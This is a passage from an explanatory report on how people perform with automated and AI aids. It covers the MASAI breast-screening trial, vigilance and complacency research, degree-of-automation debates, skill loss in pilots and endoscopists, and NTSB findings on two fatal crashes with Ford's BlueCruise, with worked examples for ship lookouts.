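Showing the marks only after the reader has examined the whole image is one way to protect the unaided search. The US Food and Drug Administration required this order for computer-aided detection, although some researchers have suggested that viewing the image without marks first has its own drawbacks. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, studied a related problem, in which people end a search too soon because they have seen a cue that is usually relevant. If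 early quitting is the main cause of missed targets, hiding the marks at first can help only if the reader searches properly before revealing them.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read the images of 52,872 women, as usual, and the images of the other 53,043 went through a procedure that used AI.

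According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings in the images to help radiologists decide where to look.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives interim results of a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. If the workload figure counts readings, women in the AI group averaged about 1.1 readings each instead of two, so most had only one.

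Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The final analysis, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers. It defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that a radiologist overlooked and some that grew later.

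HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 cases compared with 93. A difference of 11 could easily arise by chance, and the lead author said in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The researchers had set out to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than an agreed margin, and they found that it was not.

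According to figures from epocrates, ordinary double reading detected 73.8% of the cancers in its group. With 93 interval cancers, this implies that screening found about 262. A 29% increase with AI implies about 338, or roughly 76 more. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI procedure did not raise the rate of false alarms.

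Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have found a round or more later, when they were larger, and some might never have caused symptoms. Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* describes the extra cancers as mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is consistent with useful early detection but does not rule out unnecessary treatment. Results from later rounds would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

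The MASAI trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks, because no group had marks with the usual two readers, or risk scores without marks. The scores may have helped by sending the most suspicious images to two people, and the marks may have helped by directing each reader's eyes. Epocrates suggests that AI-supported single reading could replace double reading, but that goes beyond the trial, in which the riskiest examinations still had two readers. The trial also measured the whole screening procedure, so radiologists could sometimes have followed a wrong AI rating even though the overall result was good.

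### From still images to moving scenes

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in classic studies of people keeping watch, the signal appears briefly and then disappears, whereas in medical screening the image stays until the reader chooses to move on. This difference matters when applying these results elsewhere. A radiologist can check a mark, return to the rest of the image and compare both breasts. A ship's officer may see an unlit boat only when it rises on a wave, and may miss it while checking a box on the other side of the screen.

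MASAI's way of allocating readers is even harder to copy because it relies on images that can wait for a second specialist. An officer alone on the bridge at night can call for another lookout, but the traffic keeps moving in the meantime. A pilot or air traffic controller also has to speak on the radio and make decisions while searching. Baggage screening is closer to mammography because the image is still, although a queue of passengers limits how long the screener can study it.

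Cues are riskier in a moving scene, but could also be more useful, because a few seconds matter more there. Saving five seconds on a mammogram is a small gain in efficiency, while a driver at 30 m/s covers 150 m in that time. Neither the laboratory searches nor MASAI measured how the benefit and risk balance when the operator has a deadline and several other tasks.

Swedish doctors could also learn which cancers screening had missed, because women returned with symptoms or for the next round of screening. Crews rarely keep a record of the small boats they failed to notice. Without one, a shipowner cannot tell whether a camera system has made officers better at finding boats overall or only quicker at finding the ones it marks.

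### When a cue gives a net gain

Let $m$ be the share of targets that the aid marks. If operators find a share $H_m$ of the marked targets and $H_u$ of the unmarked ones, and would find $H_0$ of all targets without the aid, the aid increases the number found when:

$$mH_m+(1-m)H_u>H_0$$

Suppose officers find 70% of small boats unaided. With the aid, they find 95% of the boats it marks but only 50% of the others. If the aid marks 44% of the boats, officers find the same share as they would without it. If it marks 80%, they find 86% of all the boats, a gain of 16 percentage points.

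In MASAI, the extra cancers that radiologists found with the aid evidently outweighed any unmarked ones they missed because of it. Without the aid, radiologists missed about a quarter of cancers, so they had much room to improve, and they had time to examine each image. The students in the 2023 headset experiment also had much room to improve, since they were wrong in a third of their unaided searches. Yeh and colleagues' participants already found almost all of the routine targets without cues, so cueing could save them time but could hardly raise the number they found. They also did worse on the most important targets when cued.

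The formula counts every target equally, which can hide such a loss. If the 20% of boats without a mark are mostly small and unlit, officers are now worse at finding the boats that radar and AIS are also likely to miss. A test of a ship's camera system should therefore measure how often officers find unlit boats and people in the water, with and without the system, separately from the larger vessels that make up most of the traffic.

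## Attention and skill under reliable automation

Search experiments last seconds or minutes, so they cannot show how an officer is affected by standing four-hour watches with the same camera system for years. Over that time, a good aid can lead the officer to pay less attention, check less often and get little practice in the skills it has taken over. This may do no harm while the aid works, but it becomes a problem when salt covers the lens at two in the morning and the officer has to find the boats unaided.

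### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in their watches. In one test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps. They had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. The share of these jumps they detected fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half-hour, then declined much more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

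Fading attention adds to the tendency to miss rare targets. An officer may miss an unlit boat even at the start of a watch because such boats are rare, and is more likely to miss one an hour later.

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines over time. Some argue that sustained attention is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity, and others that monotonous tasks give people too little to do, so their minds wander. Part of the decline also occurs because people need stronger evidence before they report a signal, rather than because they become less able to detect one. Later studies found the same decline in people looking for computer intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

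This kind of watching is still needed with an aid, because someone has to notice when the aid fails. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. A camera system's failure to detect boats fits all four descriptions if the officer is looking at the radar and the camera's screen shows open water.

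### Why a reliable aid gets fewer checks

Even a fully alert officer has reason to check a good aid less often, because every check takes time from something else. A simple model shows how much less often. Suppose the camera system sometimes stops working and stays that way until the officer checks it. If the officer checks every $T$ minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for $T/2$ minutes on average, and the total cost per minute is:

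$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda kT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

Here $c$ is the burden of one check, $\lambda$ is the number of failures per minute, and $k$ is the harm from each minute of unnoticed failure. If the system fails once every ten hours and a minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as the burden of 12 checks, the best interval between checks is ten minutes. If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval is 100 minutes.

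Over 1,000 hours, the first system fails 100 times for five minutes each, leaving the operator without a working aid for 500 minutes in total. The better system fails once, for 50 minutes, which is a tenth of that total but ten times as long as each of the first system's failures. So an operator who behaves sensibly will still be slow to notice the rare failure of a very good system.

In the model, the officer knows the failure rate, but real officers have to guess it from experience. Suppose an officer has worked eight hours a day for three weeks and seen no failure. Those 168 hours rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one failure in 56 hours. At that rate, the officer should check every 24 minutes. An officer who took three weeks without a failure as proof of the better system, and checked every 100 minutes, would be complacent by this standard.

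*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

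After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so high reliability alone apparently does not explain the difference. People may have less reason to keep looking at a system that always behaves the same way.

In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that participants in the first experiment had shifted their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it. A ship's officer who also has radio calls and paperwork to handle is in a situation more like the first experiment. But the results do not show how much checking would have been right, so they only partly answer Dekker and Hollnagel's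 objection to the term.

### Rebuilding the picture after a failure

An operator who checks less often also knows less about the situation. An operator who has lost track of the situation because automation has been handling it is "out of the loop." If the automation fails, this operator has to notice the failure, work out what is happening and then act.

The second step can take minutes. In the crossing example at the start, the other vessel was three miles off at 02:00 and on course to collide with the ship at 02:18. Suppose the display that tracks vessels fails at 02:06, leaving the officer with raw radar echoes and the view from the window. An officer who has followed the situation remembers the earlier bearing, sees from the unchanged bearing that the ships are on a collision course, and has 12 minutes to turn. One who has been doing paperwork notices the failure at 02:12, when the vessel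 is a mile away. This officer can read its bearing in seconds, but a single bearing doesn't show whether the ships will collide. A second reading three minutes later leaves three minutes to turn.

Endsley and Kiris studied this problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, software that makes recommendations from stored rules. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, and then the expert system failed. Participants with low situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure. They had mostly seen the relevant facts but understood them less well. Keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

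Keeping a person in part of the task also helped in a weapons experiment. In the partly automated condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. They made larger tracking errors when they did everything by hand, so partial and full automation both helped. The reported measures come from working automation and do not show how well pilots would have recovered from a failure.

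Accident records show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review that identified 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. Similar failures contributed to accidents in power grids and oil drilling. Such counts cannot show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall, because there is no comparable record of the accidents it prevented.

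### Do higher degrees of automation make failures worse?

A system that recommends a turn does more of the officer's work than one that only marks a vessel, so it has a higher degree of automation. Many researchers expect higher degrees to improve performance while the system works and to worsen it after a failure, a pattern they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means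 that it fell with every step.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the prediction, but the results of individual experiments varied. Five of the 11 that measured awareness found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), tested the idea that intermediate levels of automation keep operators involved. The awareness figure also includes mistakes such as following wrong advice, so it partly duplicates the performance figures. Tau uses only rankings, so it indicates the direction of an effect but not its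 size, and a small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a large one.

The strongest result concerned the step from informing operators to choosing actions for them. Six experiments covered this step, but only two measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team carried out both. The average tau for performance after failure was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to understand the situation. The result would give designers a good reason to leave decisions with the operator, but two experiments are a thin basis for a general design rule.

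In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that any of these findings applied to professionals. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure. It used air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned the scale of automation levels itself. Several airlines had written policies around fixed levels, then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot's features in ways that cannot be ranked by level.

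In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full simulator of their control room, with a computer system that helped them carry out procedures. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Workload and performance after a failure also did not change as predicted.

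Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulation, a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer system kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve, but that would not show how they would cope if the aid itself gave a wrong instruction. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, which is one half of the trade-off.

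In their reply, Wickens and colleagues also raise two objections about measurement. The first is that the awareness test asked which readings mattered at a given moment, and an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The second is that Jamieson and Skraaning too readily dismissed the crews' own ratings, which suggested that crews were more out of the loop with more automation. However, such self-ratings have the same weakness as SART.

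The small number of crews was another weakness. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study could therefore have reported "no effect observed" even if there was a moderate effect.

The reply shows that the simulator study did not directly test what happens when an aid fails. It does not provide evidence that the trade-off holds for professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains an open question. The study is also informative for a plant operator, because machinery fails more often than some aids do, and the crews lost nothing measurable when the aid kept working. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reported complacency in experts too, so it would be unsafe to assume that a licence protects an operator whose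 aid gives a wrong instruction.

In later exchanges, researchers have continued to dispute what counts as an automation failure. The question matters for AI aids because they can fail without stopping. If a camera system labels a drifting container "vessel", every indicator on the bridge still shows the system running normally. The nuclear experiment included no comparable failure.

### The ironies of automation and of AI

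Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to handle whatever they could not automate, which is usually the hardest part. The operator must also monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than a person, and often cannot tell whether the machine's decisions are right.

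She argues that people keep a skill by using it, and that automation removes most occasions to do so. The first generation of operators can take over competently because they once did the job by hand, but their successors will never have done it. The more successful the automation, the more its owner may therefore need to spend on training people for the rare occasion when it fails.

Endsley's 2023 paper extends this list to AI with five ironies of its own. The evidence she cites for them is uneven:

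| Irony | Main evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not intelligent enough for many of its tasks | Errors by the first version of ChatGPT; trouble with noisy camera data | Whether newer systems have the same limits |
| More intelligent and adaptive AI is harder to understand | Users form inaccurate ideas of how AI works and resist correction | Whether understanding gets worse as AI improves |
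| More capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its faults | People judge their own awareness poorly; a survey of Tesla drivers | Whether more capable AI makes this worse |
| More intelligent AI has limits and biases that are harder to see | Known biases in hiring and face recognition; advice sways people's decisions | Whether users catch fewer faults in better AI |
| AI that communicates naturally is harder to judge | ChatGPT produced false accounts on 80 of 100 misinformation topics | Whether people would judge the same content better in another format |

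The first irony has aged worst, because it describes systems from early 2023. Its point about noisy camera data still applies.

The best data concern how well people judge their own awareness. Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings matched direct measurements very poorly. In the survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported over-reliance. These answers do not necessarily conflict. Endsley suggests that drivers may see more at some times, because the car frees them to look around, and less at others. Their awareness becomes more variable, and they cannot easily tell when it is low.

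This evidence supports the existence of general difficulties, but four of the five ironies make a stronger claim, that the difficulty grows as the AI improves. Testing that claim would require giving comparable operators a weaker and a stronger AI aid and measuring how many faults they catch with each. None of the evidence in the table comes from such a comparison. The evidence for the fifth irony is also incomplete, because the test of ChatGPT counted how often it produced false accounts but didn't measure how often readers believed them.

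Even so, the third and fourth are reasonable predictions from older research on automation. One reason to expect them is that, in the checking model above, a sensible operator looks less often as failures become rarer. The second is more doubtful for many aids at sea or in a control room. It partly concerns systems that keep learning while people use them, but a ship's detector may stay the same until its maker issues an update. An officer then needs to know when an update has changed the detector, which is simpler than keeping track of one that changes every day.

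In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley calls herself "a cautious optimist about the future" of AI, although she considers it far from trustworthy enough for safety-critical uses. She also acknowledges in her 2023 paper that there is relatively little research on how AI affects the skills people need.

### Manual flying

Pilots have used capable autopilots for decades, so aviation has had longer than most fields to observe how automation affects skills. Reports of skill loss go back to at least 1980. Measurements suggest that pilots retain some skills better than others.

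In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

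A larger study found that manual flying skills suffer too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. This is good evidence that lack of practice impairs manual flying, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause. Long-haul pilots fly far fewer landings a month, so they would get less practice even if every landing were manual.

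The two results are compatible if pilots' hand control declines measurably but usually stays adequate, while their ability to keep a mental picture of the flight declines more seriously. For a ship's officer, the comparable worry is less about steering than about judging from two bearings whether another vessel will pass clear, a calculation that software now does continuously.

### Air traffic controllers' own reports

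Evidence on air traffic controllers is much weaker. In an allAfrica article, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, describes a survey from her doctoral research in aviation law. The respondents worked in South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, Britain, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. They reported complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills, and said their workload increased when automated systems failed.

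These findings are all self-reported, and the article does not give the number of respondents or the share who reported each problem. People may notice that they use a skill less without knowing how much worse they have become at it. None of the respondents knew how their workplace was already using AI, so the survey cannot separate the effects of AI from those of older automation. The survey is more informative about what controllers can observe directly. Most said that their automated systems did not work together and that they used unofficial workarounds, some of which led to aircraft coming too close together.

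Hendrikse also notes that accidents in South African general aviation (mostly private and small-scale flying) rose 69% in 2021–2022 from the previous year. She asks why this happened if new technology was supposed to improve safety. The comparison is weak evidence about automation because the previous year fell in the pandemic, when many aircraft stayed on the ground.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

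The most direct evidence that an AI aid might reduce its users' skill comes from colonoscopies at four medical centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, some of which can become cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

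*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so the same doctors worked both with and without AI.

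| Period | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it reflects a real loss of performance, roughly one in five examinations that would previously have found an adenoma no longer did.

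However, the study was observational, and the number of examinations at the centres rose by 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second period. Patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex did not capture, since the increase could have brought in more people at low risk.

The third row of the table gives some support to these explanations. Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before, although that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, so a lower rate with it may mean that the patients or working conditions had changed. Alternatively, the software may have made up for only half of what the doctors had lost. The study cannot show which explanation is right because it had no group of doctors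 who worked without AI in both periods.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with thousands of examinations behind them to forget how to recognise an adenoma, and they could more easily have changed a habit. A doctor who has come to expect a box round each growth may scan the bowel wall less actively when the software is off. This would be closer to the attention problem in the complacency experiments than to lost skill, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the software.

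A useful replication would follow doctors who start using AI and others who do not over the same months, keep their caseloads similar, and record where they look. Testing them again after a period without the software would help distinguish a habit from a lasting loss. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, reported results with the AI in use, so it does not show how radiologists read images after the AI is removed.

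### How much a lost skill matters

Skill loss does not by itself make an aid harmful, because operators need the skill only when the aid is unavailable or wrong. Earlier, officers who found 70% of small boats unaided found 86% with a good camera system. Suppose that after a year with it, they find only 60% when it is off. They still find more boats overall than before as long as the system works for more than about 38% of the time:

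$$0.86a+0.60(1-a)>0.70\quad\Rightarrow\quad a>\frac{0.10}{0.26}\approx0.38$$

Here $a$ is the share of boats that appear while the system is working. Almost any commercial system would pass this test if it broke down at random. But spray and fog can disable a camera just when small boats are hardest to see, so the officer is most likely to need the weakened skill on nights when even a practised lookout would struggle.

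## Drivers supervising partial automation

A car's camera and radar can support the driver in two ways. With automatic emergency braking, the driver steers, brakes and watches the road as usual, and the car brakes only when a crash is close and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. With partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but relies on the driver to watch for situations it cannot handle and to catch its errors.

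### Crashes that emergency braking prevents

In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, published one of the largest studies of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, covering about 98 million vehicles. Among cars from model years 2021 to 2023, those with both systems ran into the vehicle ahead 52% less often than those without them. For model years 2015 to 2017, the reduction was 46%.

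A simple count of crashes would be misleading, because cars with the equipment may cover different distances on different roads. Researchers often correct for this by also counting how often each group of cars gets hit from behind, which a car's own emergency braking can do little to prevent. The reduction is then:

$$E=1-\frac{S_1/R_1}{S_0/R_0}$$

Here $S$ is the number of times the cars struck a vehicle in front, $R$ is the number of times another vehicle struck them from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark cars with and without the system. If cars without it struck 1,000 vehicles and were struck from behind 1,000 times, while cars with it struck 480 and were also struck 1,000 times, the reduction is 52%. The formula corrects for time spent in traffic, but not fully for how carefully the owners drive.

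The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had found a similar figure, 50%, in 2017. The benefit for pedestrians is less certain. The carmakers' partnership found a 9% reduction in crashes with people outside vehicles. A 2022 IIHS study found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no reduction in the dark on unlit roads.

These averages also don't show how well a car brakes for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed. When Ford built the cars in the two crashes described below, US tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, and European tests to about 50 mph.

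### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls the safety benefits of partial automation "more questionable" than those of emergency braking.

In a 2024 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Jessica Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs equipped with partial automation with the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance aids, such as emergency braking. After she controlled for other factors, including headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing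 further reduction in insurance claims either.

The comparison covered Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so newer systems could perform differently. It also counted crashes in cars that had the system whether or not the driver was using it. Suppose drivers use partial automation for a tenth of their driving, and it prevents 30% of crashes during that time. If crashes are spread evenly over their driving, the total falls by only 3%, which is hard to detect. A 30% increase during use would be equally hard to detect. The study is good evidence against a large overall benefit, but it doesn't establish whether drivers are safer or less safe while the system is on.

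### How drivers change with use

In a four-week IIHS field trial published in 2021, ten volunteers drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the NTSB cites several other studies in which drivers looked away for longer, or did more things unrelated to driving, with partial automation than when driving manually.

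A 2025 IIHS field trial, which the NTSB also cites, found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. This supports Endsley's prediction that people compensate less well for more capable automation, although the trial did not measure how many faults drivers caught.

Owners also differ in what they believe the car can do. In a survey of people with systems from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel.

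Warnings do not necessarily reverse these habits. In another study, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The cars detected hands by the turning force on the wheel, so some of these drivers may have had a hand on it but applied too little force to register. Manufacturers have added cameras that track the driver's eyes because even a perfect hand detector would not show whether the driver was watching the road.

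### The Volvo test-track experiment

Watching the road is not enough if the driver expects the car to act. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid.

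Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their responsibility to supervise it. Some also received reminders whenever they stopped supervising, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. In interviews, drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the object. The NTSB cites the experiment as evidence that drivers can detect a hazard and still expect the automation to respond.

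With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%. The rate on real roads could be lower, because people on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt. The rate also combines two kinds of object, and a driver who understands the situation may reasonably choose to drive over a bag. But a driver who sees the object and waits for the car to brake has misjudged what will happen next, which is a failure of projection in Endsley's model.

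### The San Antonio crash

Ford's BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. On mapped motorways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph but must keep watching the road. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was using BlueCruise in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, while following directions to a charging station.

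A Honda CR-V was stopped in the lane ahead of a Ford. Street lights lit the road, at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the road was straight enough for the Ford's driver to see the Honda from 400 m away, or 12 seconds at his speed. Moments earlier, a Chevrolet driver had come up behind the Honda and avoided it with a quick lane change. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

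The Ford had sounded two alerts telling its driver to look at the road, one 29 seconds before the crash and one eight seconds before. It also recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second, split across three glances. People can recognise some hazards in less than half a second, but mainly when they expect them. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who watched brief clips of driving missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. At the scene, the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, according to Ford's notes, he said that "he was definitely paying attention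 to the road".

The second alert came early enough to prevent the crash. Eight seconds before impact, the Ford was about 267 m from the Honda. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 130 m to stop from the Ford's speed. But the driver only had to look up to silence the alert, and a glance was too short for him to realize that the Honda was stationary.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to over-reliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed to the crash. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

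The recorded glances are strong evidence that the driver was distracted, but weaker evidence that automation caused the distraction. People also look at maps when they steer by hand, and nobody had measured how this driver usually looked at maps while doing so. BlueCruise did make it easier for him to keep looking away from the road, because it kept the car in its lane while he looked at the screen for four seconds out of five.

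### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise in another 2022 Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Her car then struck the Elantra at 72 mph, killing the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of his car, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside it.

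The crash happened in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated from hospital tests that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. Another test detected the active ingredient of cannabis, but the result is hard to interpret because there was no record of when the blood sample was taken.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car alerted the driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the driver-facing camera two seconds before impact showed her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object that looked like a phone. Investigators never obtained her phone, so its use is likely but not confirmed.

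If no other traffic had blocked her view, she could have seen the Elantra from about 160 m, five seconds before impact. Under the reaction and braking assumptions above, a driver at 72 mph needs 122 m to stop, which leaves a margin of just over a second. At 45 mph, the driver needs 59 m and has a margin of five seconds. The Genesis may have blocked part of her view, and the recorded data do not go back far enough to show when it moved aside.

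The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, likely from the phone. It said the distraction stemmed from her over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It named her speed as a contributing factor and also blamed Ford for poorly integrating BlueCruise with the car's speed-limiting system, which let her use BlueCruise at 27 mph over the limit.

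An impaired driver at that speed might well have crashed without automation. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver, and presumably nearly all of those crashes involved cars under manual control. The Philadelphia crash is therefore poor evidence that BlueCruise made a crash more likely. It is better evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, because the car's driver monitor did not flag the driver as inattentive even though she was intoxicated and probably had a phone in front of her.

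### Why neither car braked

Three systems in each car might have reacted to the stopped vehicles.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never recorded moving. Both cars were travelling faster than that, so the system could not have helped. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit to avoid false braking for signs and bridges.

Emergency braking was on in both cars, but it activates only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the system tracked a moving car about 71 m ahead, almost certainly the Genesis, until 1.8 seconds before impact. It then recorded no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected the Elantra 15 m away with a confidence level of zero. The camera's software never classified the Elantra as a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection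 probably came from the radar.

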